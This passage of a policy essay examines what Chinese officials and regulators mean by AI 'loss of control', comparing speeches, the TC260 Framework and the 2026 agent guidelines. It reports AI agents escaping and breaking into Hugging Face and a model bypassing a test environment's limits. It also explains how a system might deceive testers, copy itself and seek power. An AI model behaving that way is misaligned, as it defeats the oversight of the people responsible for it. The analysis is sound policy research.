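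Ding said what could cause a disaster but not what the disaster would be. The best clue is his reference to the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity, two fields in which a mistake can kill very large numbers of people. He may have chosen them for that reason, or because the UN already has an established role in both and he was arguing that it should have the central role in governing AI. Either way, three months before Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented", Ding, a member of the Standing Committee, had told a foreign audience that AI could go badly wrong.

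Two less senior diplomats spoke about related matters in 2026. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation, a human failure in which one government misjudges another's intentions. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes both remarks under a subheading about Xi and human control, but it doesn't report either official saying anything about AI escaping control.

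### Li Qiang in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, a year before Xi did. He said that AI's risks and challenges had "drawn widespread attention" and that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus", according to the Taipei Times. In the first phrase, Li acknowledged that people were worried, but he didn't say what worried them or whether he shared their concern.

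He was more specific about access to technology, warning that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". He named the shortage of chips and computing power as a bottleneck. Washington had been widening its restrictions on chip exports to China, so his listeners would have understood that he meant the United States. He offered to share China's advances with developing countries and announced plans for a Chinese-led international body on AI. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, made the same argument at a later meeting, warning against "unilateralism and protectionism".

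The newspaper's report mentions jobs and loss of control in the reporter's own background sentence, but doesn't attribute views on either to Li. It also quotes a warning about loss of control that a foreign scientist gave the conference that day. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, said AI was like a tiger cub, which its owner must train not to kill him when it grows up.

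### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest account of AI's dangers by any of these officials. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal, as Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports. Chen listed six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
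2. AI finds flaws in computer systems and helps to write malicious software, which makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users give secrets away by entering them into foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security.
5. AI unsettles society at home through opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
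6. AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

None of the six is AI escaping human control. The closest the Chinese text of his list comes is a comment on open-source AI agents, such as the one nicknamed "Lobster". An outsider can remotely take over the permissions these agents have on a user's device, but the agent is then still under a person's control.

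In July, agents belonging to the American company OpenAI had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This would have been a better example for Chen, but he didn't use it. When he discussed American AI, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, and presented them as weapons that some countries and organisations could use. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China.

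Chen can't have overlooked Xi's position. In Cowhig's English translation (2026), the essay opens with a summary of Xi's guidance on AI under eight headings, and according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard, Chen's complaint about technology controls echoes Xi's speech in Shanghai two months before. Xi also spoke in that speech of forestalling loss of control, but Chen's list includes technology controls and omits loss of control. The most likely reason is that his ministry deals with spies and saboteurs, and a machine acting on its own is neither. The omission also suggests that officials don't yet have to mention loss of control whenever they discuss the risks of AI.

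His proposed remedies fit the risks he listed. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted stricter security reviews, new laws, more research on chips and software, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. Xi had also asked for monitoring and early warning. The same platform could presumably be used to detect foreign data theft or models that don't follow their operators' instructions, so officials who agree on building it may have quite different dangers in mind.

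Less than two weeks earlier, on 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had listed five AI risks at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports her list. Like Chen, she included misuse of AI and the dominance of a few countries over the technology. Her other three were weaknesses that developers can't fully remove, dangers that change as new uses appear, and leaps in models' abilities that overturn existing approaches to safety. With these leaps, she said, the risk of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控) was emerging.

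Wang was answering a reporter from Chinese state television, so she had little reason to borrow the phrase to please foreigners. Her words are good evidence that the regulator's specialists take the danger seriously and can say so publicly. They are much weaker evidence of what the CAC's director or the Politburo thinks, because she is a deputy bureau head, several ranks below a minister.

### Officials who promote AI

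Even within the CAC, what officials say seems to depend on the subject of the meeting. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, addressed a forum on frontier AI models. Li Jing's *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (2025) quotes him as calling AI "an irreversible trend of our time" and promising that China would keep prioritizing its development. At another forum there, Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, said that AI "cannot deviate from the direction of human civilizational progress". He and other officials called for legal "red lines", ethical guidelines and technical standards to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", in the words of China Daily (2025). Xi used the same stock phrase in 2018. Li Mingzheng's focus on the law is natural for a justice official, but he was vague about what the law should prevent.

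The science and industry ministers are the most interesting of this group because both were writing about Xi's January speech on future industries, in which he named the danger. On 1 June 2026, *Qiushi* published both the speech and an essay by the science minister, Yin Hejun, *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance* (2026).

Yin begins with a long survey of where technology is heading. He writes that AI is moving from specialised towards general intelligence, and that agents are an important new direction. Many AI safety researchers regard these two developments as the main sources of danger. In the survey, Yin treats both as progress and sees the danger as another country achieving them first. He argues that whoever makes breakthroughs faster will command future industries and strategic competition, and that China must act knowing that "advancing slowly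 is also to retreat".

That day, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, published *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (2026) in the *People's Daily*. He argues that these industries matter because Britain rose with the steam engine and the United States with the computer and the internet, and says China must now gain "the first-mover advantage". He expects AI in robots to help care for the elderly. He doesn't mention loss of control in making this case, though his ministry is responsible for putting AI into factories.

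### How far office and audience explain the differences

The officials' jobs explain much of how they talk about AI. Chen is responsible for finding enemies, Yin and Li Lecheng for industrial growth, and Li Mingzheng for laws. Wang's agency has to deal with faults in AI systems, and she spoke more directly about losing control of AI than the other officials who addressed Chinese audiences.

The message also varied with the audience. Ding, Li Qiang and the diplomats told foreigners that AI needs common rules and fair access, a position that suits China because it is short of advanced chips and wants more say in international bodies. Officials writing for Chinese readers were blunter about winning. Chen made both arguments in one essay, calling AI a strategic battleground between the major powers and asking for an open and fair international system.

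But office and audience can't explain everything, because Zhang and Fu had the same job and the same listeners, yet differed. Zhang also spoke of loss of control three years before Xi raised it in Shanghai, and Chen left it off his list two months after Xi's speech, so the differences can't simply be a result of Xi making the subject acceptable. This comparison covers only about a dozen officials, mostly people whom journalists thought worth quoting, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

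None of these officials is reported to have named unemployment as a danger of AI, although it is one of the most common public worries about the technology elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that none of them runs employment policy. Ministers responsible for jobs may well have said more.

These statements suggest that the warning about loss of control hasn't spread through the government as widely as "self-reliance" in technology, which ministers of all kinds regularly mention. But an official who doesn't mention loss of control may still think it possible. Chen may believe that another ministry should deal with it, and Yin may think a patriotic essay on innovation is the wrong place to bring it up.

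### Scientists don't speak for the government

The most alarming Chinese statements about AI come from scientists. In MIRI's memo, the warnings of extinction or "existential" risk come from the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zeng Yi and Xiao Qian, a security specialist at Tsinghua University. None of the officials it quotes goes that far. The memo labels each speaker correctly, but it lists quotations from the government and from "prominent figures" together, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that Chinese leaders have warned of human extinction.

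At the Security Council meeting of 2023, Zeng said that AI could cause the extinction of humankind, and China's ambassador asked for a stop button. The ambassador was speaking for China, but Zeng was not. China Daily (2023) lists Zeng among the people who briefed the Council, along with the UN secretary-general and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Clark was not speaking for the United States either. Zeng's remarks are easy to mistake for China's official position because he works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution.

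Government scientists in China are less independent than an American executive, and Beijing would probably have been displeased if Zeng had embarrassed it. His freedom to say such things in New York suggests that the authorities tolerated his opinion, though they may not share it. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who has also voiced concern about superhuman AI, belong to the leadership of CnAISDA, the network that deals with foreign AI safety institutes. That gives them a semi-official standing in China that Hinton, for example, doesn't have, and it makes their influence on policy worth investigating. Their words are still evidence only of what Chinese leaders could have heard, and quoting Zeng can't substitute for a statement from a minister.

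## What do Chinese officials mean by "loss of control"?

Chinese officials use "loss of control" (失控) and "controllable" (可控) for at least six things, from a faulty self-driving car to an AI system that tries to take power from people. Experts working under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator, have openly described this last possibility, but they don't explain its causes the way alignment researchers do. That is one reason specialists disagree about whether China's leaders share those researchers' fears.

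Chinese writing on AI has no settled definition of "loss of control", according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The paper, by a scholar of military law, proposes that an AI system is out of control if it doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and step in. This definition is very broad because either condition is enough. A translation program that turns a contract into nonsense meets the first, even though anyone can close the program. AI safety researchers are mostly concerned with systems that meet both conditions, though they also recognise degrees of loss of control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts cases into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control.

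The glossary also borrows two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips the group and helps plan its operations, and "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company that trains an agent and plans its work has overall control of it, but not effective control of a break-in that nobody at the company ordered.

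### Six meanings of control

Most of these meanings appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding list of AI risks and ways to reduce them. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it in September 2024. A year later, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released an expanded version. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), both bodies come under the CAC, and contributors to the second version included leading universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

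Suppose a Chinese electricity company puts an AI agent in charge of balancing a city's power supply. Officials could worry about control of this agent in six ways.

The agent may work perfectly but depend on American chips that Washington could stop selling. This is the worry behind Xi's phrase "autonomously controllable" (自主可控). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) criticizes "unilateral coercive measures" by "certain countries" that could cut off chips, software and tools.

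The agent may also give customers a politically unacceptable answer. The 2025 document calls for "safety guardrails", filters on a model's inputs and outputs, to ensure the "controllability" of the content it generates. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes that China's detailed technical standards are meant partly to ensure that chatbots don't return "any politically undesirable information" (Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*).

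In a more ordinary failure, the agent would misread a sensor and black out a district. The 2024 document uses "loss of control" in this sense when it discusses AI in energy, finance, traffic and medicine. It lists loss of control alongside degraded performance and interruptions, and attributes it to "improper use or external attacks". An engineer might similarly say that a driver lost control of a car on ice.

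Or the agent may buy power from a neighbouring province without asking the manager. The issue here is the user's authority. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that give users the final say over an AI agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times. The 2024 Framework had already asked users in important sectors to keep AI "under human authorization" and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

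A terrorist might also persuade the model behind the agent to explain how to make nerve gas. The 2025 document calls this "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The state loses control of the knowledge, while the AI system does what the terrorist asks.

Finally, the agent may copy itself to other computers, gather resources and resist the people who try to stop it. Only this meaning matches what AI safety researchers fear most.

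An English headline about Chinese regulators wanting "controllable" AI could therefore refer to any of the six. Even 失控 is ambiguous, because the same drafters use it for machines that malfunction, machines that rebel against human control, and dangerous know-how that leaks.

### AI that competes with humans for power

TC260's 2024 Framework covers AI rebellion in one sentence, which describes a future risk that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". This is the last item in the Framework's list of risks, under "ethical risks". The two items before it are discrimination and AI's effects on the traditional social order, such as changing attitudes to work and having children.

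A table at the end of the document matches each risk with technical remedies. For AI that seizes control, it lists only emergency controls on systems used in government departments, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety. It lists the same controls for disruption of the social order. The remedy fits the danger badly, because an AI system that escaped from a company's research laboratory might not be in use in any of those fields, and then the requirement wouldn't apply to it. The drafters seem to have thought the scenario worth including without working out how to prevent it.

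They gave it more attention in 2025. In the new version, an AI's intelligence makes a sudden "leap" beyond what anyone expected. The AI then acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, which creates a risk that it will compete with humans for control. The leap is an important addition because it makes ordinary monitoring less effective. Testers can see danger approaching if a model's abilities grow steadily, but after a leap, a model could become dangerous between tests. Wang Lihong of the CAC was probably drawing on this clause, or on the thinking behind it, when she connected such leaps with "extreme loss of control" a year later.

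The Chinese text is more guarded than some of the English. In both 2024 and 2025, the drafters wrote that such a development can't be ruled out (不排除), which commits them to very little about how likely it is. China Daily keeps this wording in its translation of the 2025 clause, but the official English version of the 2024 text has the firmer "there is a risk".

The 2025 version also has a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). It says that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and always under human control, and it calls for strict prevention of uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". Whatever "controllable" means in other uses of this stock phrase, here it must include control of the AI itself, because the text goes straight on to human survival.

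The remedies are also more specific than in 2024. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix requires people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and that the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker might automatically cut an AI agent's internet access as soon as it tried to copy itself. According to Tsinghua CISS, the drafters also want developers to test regularly whether a model poses a risk of loss of control. These tests will probably matter more than the emergency controls, because a switch in the operator's building can't stop copies already running elsewhere.

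Even this document doesn't separate the risk of AI escaping human control from the risk of people misusing it. In its paragraph on building a consensus about the risk of AI loss of control, the first recommendation is to restrict the use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work to prevent abuse. Testing for loss of control comes last.

### The expert interpretation

The CAC later published an expert interpretation of the new principle on its website. The Straits Times reports that the text describes the principle's purpose as guarding against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and refers to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". The phrase "breaking loose" is more informative than the wording about survival, which comes from the Framework itself, because it would be an odd way to describe a blackout or a rude chatbot. The CAC presumably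 approved the text before publishing it, so it is good evidence that the regulator accepts this reading of 失控. However, it is an expert's commentary, not a statement by the agency's leaders.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another explainer that the new version introduced the "existential risks that AI might bring" into policy, as Sheehan and Singer translate him. His two examples were AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour and people who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. His use of "existential" therefore doesn't show that he was thinking mainly of AI acting on its own.

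Sheehan and Singer think the Framework is aimed mainly at a Chinese audience, although both versions appeared with an official English translation. The authorities released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where they could have presented it, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. The alarming language is therefore less likely to have been chosen for diplomatic reasons, which makes it better evidence of what the regulator's experts believe. It is weaker evidence of priorities, because the document covers nearly 30 risks and Sheehan and Singer couldn't tell how the Party ranks them, although they expect political control of content to stay at the top.

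### "Inherent and secondary risks"

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Both adjectives also appear in the Framework, which helps explain what he may have meant.

In 2024 the drafters divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that came from its use. The inherent risks included models whose reasoning nobody can follow, biased or false answers, poisoned training data and stolen models. They also included foreign export restrictions, which are "inherent" to AI only because it depends on chips. In 2025 the drafters added a third group for wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards office in China, calls these "derivative" risks, translating the same word that Xi's translators rendered as "secondary". Its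 examples include lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies, and threats to education and innovation.

Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists self-aware AI beyond human control as a derivative risk, alongside job losses, electricity use and students' loss of creativity. Most readers would expect an AI system that seeks power to count as an inherent risk, because the problem lies in the system. The article mistakenly attributes the three groups of risks to the framework's 2024 version, which had only two. Its placement of the scenario still fits that version, whose drafters put it among the risks of using AI.

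In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, Arcesati suggests that his distinction between inherent and secondary risks might be a clue that he worries about flaws in how models are designed. If his drafters took the terms from the Framework, "inherent" refers mainly to familiar flaws such as opaque reasoning and false answers. Xi's phrase would still cover AI escaping human control, but as a "secondary" risk, along with unemployment and power consumption. The phrase alone therefore can't show that he was thinking of escape.

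Xi's speechwriters may well have worked from the Framework's three groups of risks. Xi named the inherent and secondary risks, then asked for measures against "abuses and malicious use", which are prominent in the remaining group. If the speechwriters did use the Framework, the 2025 clause about AI competing with humans for control is probably part of the background to his warning about loss of control at the end of the speech. This inference rests on shared vocabulary and doesn't show that Xi had read the clause.

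### Control as human judgement

People can also lose control even when an AI system works as instructed. Suppose a judge uses one to draft rulings. At first she checks every draft, but the drafts are good, so after a year she signs them unread. The system has followed every instruction, and she can switch it off at any time. But she no longer decides the cases, and if she continues, she may lose the ability to decide them herself.

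On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, *Qiushi* published an essay that treats human control in roughly this way. Arcesati says that the essay, if taken at face value, suggests the Party is leaning towards a wider definition, which includes preserving human judgement, "subjectivity" and power. "Subjectivity" means roughly the capacity to think and act for oneself, and other translators call it human agency. The essay is worth noticing because of *Qiushi*'s standing and the date, but its publication there doesn't mean that Xi shares every idea in it.

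The idea wasn't entirely new. In 2024 the Framework said users in important sectors should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, and in 2025 it warned that dependence on AI tools could erode people's capacity to learn and create. Xi's question in Shanghai about how humans are to get along with machines that think fits this wider meaning at least as well as it fits a fear of rebellion.

The two meanings are compatible. The policy scholar Xue Lan used both in a July 2026 interview with the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026). He warned against handing all thinking over to technology and said people must never delegate value judgements to AI. He also called loss of control the "most concerning" of three kinds of risk, ahead of misuse and damage to society. His example was AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody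 knows how capable it may become. Xue advises the government but doesn't speak for it.

### Which causes the texts name

Three prominent Chinese scholars, Xue, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, have described loss of control as alignment researchers do. They co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

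Alignment researchers usually give a three-step explanation of how this could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding good results, but the system may learn a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Whatever its goal is, a capable system has a reason to gather money and computers and to avoid being switched off, because both make it more likely to succeed. It also has a reason to behave well during tests, because developers would retrain it if they discovered its real goal. This argument doesn't require the system to be conscious.

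The Chinese texts name some of these causes but leave out others.

| Possible cause | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Both versions of the Framework |
| Outside attacks and technical faults | The 2024 version, as threats to services such as energy and transport |
| A sudden leap in ability | The 2025 version |
| Self-awareness | Both versions |
| A goal that differs from the intended one | Not in either version's clause on AI seeking power; a 2025 white paper on AI agents names it |
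| Deception of testers | Not in either version's clause on AI seeking power |
| Self-improvement without engineers | Not in either version's clause on AI seeking power; Xue Lan names it |

The white paper comes closest to the alignment researchers' explanation. In a passage quoted by Tsinghua CISS, it attributes loss of control over an agent partly to "objective-function misalignment", meaning that the system pursues a goal that doesn't match what people want. It says the result would be "unpredictable physical consequences", so the concern may be more about robots and industrial machines that go wrong than about software that hides its intentions.

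Both versions of the Framework mention self-awareness, but the alignment argument doesn't depend on it. Officials who expect danger when a machine "wakes up" may look for signs of consciousness and miss an unconscious system with a badly chosen goal. They may also trust a system that passes its tests, because they haven't considered that it might behave differently outside of testing.

The Framework does mention alignment. In 2024 it asked developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" under control, which sounds more like preventing offensive or biased answers than preventing escape. In 2025 it added "value alignment" to the principle about preventing loss of control. This is a step towards the alignment researchers' view, since it treats a system's values as relevant to whether people can control it. But those values could include the Party's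 political values, and then developers could count a model as aligned because it avoids forbidden subjects.

### Do the leaders share alignment researchers' fears?

In DigiChina's collection, Arcesati says Xi's "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. But she doesn't think his speech or other policy signals clearly show that the leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. She notes that Western debates emphasise existential risks from superintelligence, while the Party seems to be moving towards its wider idea of human control. If China restricts foreign access to its open-source models, as reports say it might, she thinks the motive could be safety or a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home.

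Others draw stronger conclusions from similar texts. In August 2024, before the first Framework appeared, Sheehan wrote of "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns", meaning fears that powerful AI could be catastrophic. His "China" included scientists as well as officials, and he was much less sure which dangers the leaders had in mind. A year later, he and Singer listed the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control" among the Party's fears. Reuters' article in The Straits Times goes furthest, presenting the Chinese authorities as taking the possibility of escape seriously enough to plan for it.

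The Framework shows that "loss of control" in Chinese policy sometimes means more than censorship, faulty products or foreign chips. Drafters worried only about those problems would have had no reason to write about AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power, let alone to return to the subject a year later and add a warning about human survival. At least some of the experts who advise the CAC take the risk of AI escaping human control seriously, and the CAC has let them publish that view under its guidance.

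It is harder to show that the leaders share those experts' views. The Framework is a non-binding technical document, and no member of the Politburo signed it. Xi's speech uses some of the same terms but does not repeat the Framework's account of what AI might do. Chinese authorities have started to plan, as Reuters reports, but governments also plan for disasters they consider very unlikely.

Arcesati's doubt about alignment holds up well. The Framework is better evidence for it than Xi's silence about causes, since a president who warns of a nuclear accident doesn't usually explain reactor physics. Specialists wrote the Framework for other specialists, and it covers nearly 30 risks. Yet when it describes AI competing with humans for control, it gives a sudden leap and self-awareness as the background and doesn't mention mistaken goals or deception. If the regulator's own experts don't explain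 the danger as alignment researchers do, the leaders they advise probably don't either.

But a leader can fear losing control of AI without having a theory of how it would happen. Sheehan and Singer's remark about the Party's control suggests why Chinese leaders might be prone to this fear. The Party expects to direct the army, the courts and the press, so it is unlikely to welcome a powerful AI system that nobody can control, whatever the cause.

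Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, offers an explanation that depends less on fear. She argues in DigiChina's collection that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she thinks, Beijing sees that it can't credibly lead on AI without engaging with other countries' worries about safety. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Her account fits the timing of Xi's speech in Shanghai, where he wanted to lead on AI. It fits the Framework less well, because that document described power-seeking AI in 2024, when by her account Chinese models were further behind, and was written mainly for Chinese readers.

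## Do China's rules and diplomacy match its leaders' warnings?

China's government has acted on its leaders' warnings about AI, but mostly in ways that require it to give up little. It has issued guidelines on AI agents, signed international statements and begun a dialogue with the United States. No published rule seems to require developers to test a powerful model for loss of control before releasing it, or to hold back a model that fails. Meanwhile, the government is pushing for AI to be used throughout the economy and encouraging companies to publish their models for anyone to use.

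Leaders can issue warnings without giving anything up, but if they fear losing control of AI, they should be willing to sacrifice something to prevent it, such as a few months of progress or some export sales. The Party has made large sacrifices for control before. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes its crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. The Party halted the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the private tutoring industry. It has done nothing comparable to prevent AI from escaping human control.

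However, a government could be sincerely afraid and still refuse to slow down alone. If Chinese leaders expect American companies to build dangerous systems anyway, holding back Chinese companies would put China at a large disadvantage without making anyone much safer. The most telling omissions are therefore the precautions that would burden Chinese companies little, such as testing models before release, which China could require whatever the Americans do.

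### What the rules make developers do

The main binding rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, are the Interim Measures of July 2023. The CAC's draft that April was much harsher. It would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars published articles suggesting softer wording, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version reflected many of the experts' suggestions. The economy was weak at the time, with youth unemployment at 21.3 per cent in June, and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind in AI. So when growth seemed urgent, the regulator compromised even on control of information, usually its first priority. It would probably be at least as willing to compromise on a danger that may never arrive.

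Under the final Measures, a company must carry out a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The assessment deals mainly with content, which must uphold "core socialist values". The Measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. This exemption makes sense for censorship, because an unreleased model can't spread rumours to the public, but it leaves a gap for loss of control, because an AI system could escape from its developer's computers before it is released.

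China already has much of the regulatory system it would need to close this gap. Its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes created a compulsory register of algorithms. Singer and Sheehan write that the CAC's staff also learned from these rules what information from companies is useful and which interventions are technically feasible. Adding a test for loss of control to the existing assessment would take far less work than building a new regulator, though researchers in China and elsewhere have not yet agreed on a reliable test.

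The national legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law, so it ranks above the Measures. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI that commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article gives the CAC a firmer legal basis for writing rules on AI risk later, but it sets no test that a developer must pass.

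The revised National Emergency Response Plan also covers AI. It sets out how officials should prepare for and respond to disasters, but not when a company should withhold a model. Still, emergency planning is mostly routine administrative work with no foreign audience, so the inclusion of AI is fair evidence that officials consider a serious AI accident possible. It is weaker evidence of which accident they expect, since the same plan would be useful if a faulty program cut off a city's electricity.

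The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to a rule on loss of control. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its data storage bill, and the agent starts deleting backups. To discover the problem, the developer needs a record of the agent's actions and an alarm for unusual ones. To intervene, someone must be able to pause the agent. Blocking the deletions requires a permission system that refuses them, and recovery requires another copy of the files stored where the agent can't reach it.

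These are sensible precautions against an agent that misunderstands its job, and some would also help against one that resists control. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from), manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The word "operational" suggests that the drafters had failures in everyday use in mind more than a system that seeks power. The duty is also loose, because a developer that must "improve" its ability to block an agent can comply without reaching any particular standard. Reuters mentions no penalty for failing to comply.

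Still, the guidelines call for Chinese companies to spend money on controlling their products, and such technical instructions bring the government little prestige abroad. This makes the guidelines better evidence of real concern than any of China's international statements, though the concern may be about ordinary malfunctions.

| Measure | Legal force | Who must act | Bearing on loss of control |
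|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Companies that serve the public | Assessment before release, mainly of content |
| National Emergency Response Plan, revised 2025 | Government plan | Officials | Preparation for accidents and response to them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2025 version | Voluntary | Developers and users | Recommends regular testing for loss of control |
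| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Binding | The state | Monitoring and assessment of AI risks in general |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines; no penalty reported | Developers | Better ability to discover, block and recover from misbehaviour |
| General AI law | Under study | Undecided | Unknown |

A general AI law could make the voluntary recommendations mandatory. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out of the 2025 plan. The work Sun Xiaobo mentioned to the UN in August 2026 was research, which comes before drafting.

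Chinese rules don't seem to require a strict test for loss of control, though this is hard to prove, and the CAC could ask companies for one privately when they register their models. Two specialists who follow Chinese regulation closely wrote in July 2026 as if no strict test existed. Xiaomeng Lu, of Eurasia Group, wrote in DigiChina's collection that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, expected more testing of models' abilities before release in the future. Independent testing also seems to be optional. According to Reuters, Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. Unlike the American developer Anthropic, China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors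 inside AI companies.

### AI everywhere, and models for anyone

The government has set much firmer targets for using AI than for controlling it. In the AI+ plan of August 2025, the State Council aims for a usage rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The May 2026 guidelines treat such agents as a security risk.

A government can promote a technology and regulate it without contradicting itself, as governments do with cars. But officials responsible for AI+ have a numerical target and a deadline, while developers who must get better at blocking misbehaving agents have neither. If promotion and regulation conflict, local officials will probably prioritize the one their superiors can measure.

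Some people in the Chinese system are at least thinking about how the two might fit together. Samm Sacks, of New America, a Washington think tank, attended the smaller forums at the 2026 World AI Conference and found that they focused on how to govern agents. The questions included whether agents should have legal liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from factory to scrapyard to allow real-time safety monitoring. These questions concern machines that work among people, as they will under the AI+ plan.

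Support for open models is harder to reconcile with a fear of losing control. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on other computers, and nobody can recall it.

Xi renewed China's commitment to open-source AI in the same Shanghai speech in which he spoke of forestalling loss of control. To coincide with the conference, the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and which the company said would be the world's largest open-source model (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Associated Press). In August, after Moonshot had announced the model, K3 bypassed the limits of a testing environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.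 It is unknown whether any Chinese authority had tested K3 for this sort of behaviour before its release, but if one had, the result didn't stop Moonshot from releasing it.

Open models do have safety advantages, because outsiders can inspect them and defenders can adapt them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A Chinese official could therefore support open models and sincerely believe that they make AI safer, at least against hackers.

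Schaefer offers a more commercial reason. She sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. She also thinks the policy will become harder to sustain, because companies will want to charge for models that are expensive to train and because stronger models are riskier to release. If, for safety reasons, Beijing ever stopped companies from publishing their best models and applied the restriction equally to Chinese and foreign users, that would be far stronger evidence of fear than another speech, because China would be giving up real influence.

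### Promises to other countries

China was among about thirty countries, including the United States, that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The signatories agreed that AI should be safe and "human-centric", and that countries can best deal with its risks together. None of them accepted inspections, limits on development or deadlines. China therefore gave up very little by signing, and refusing would have risked the exclusion its officials feared.

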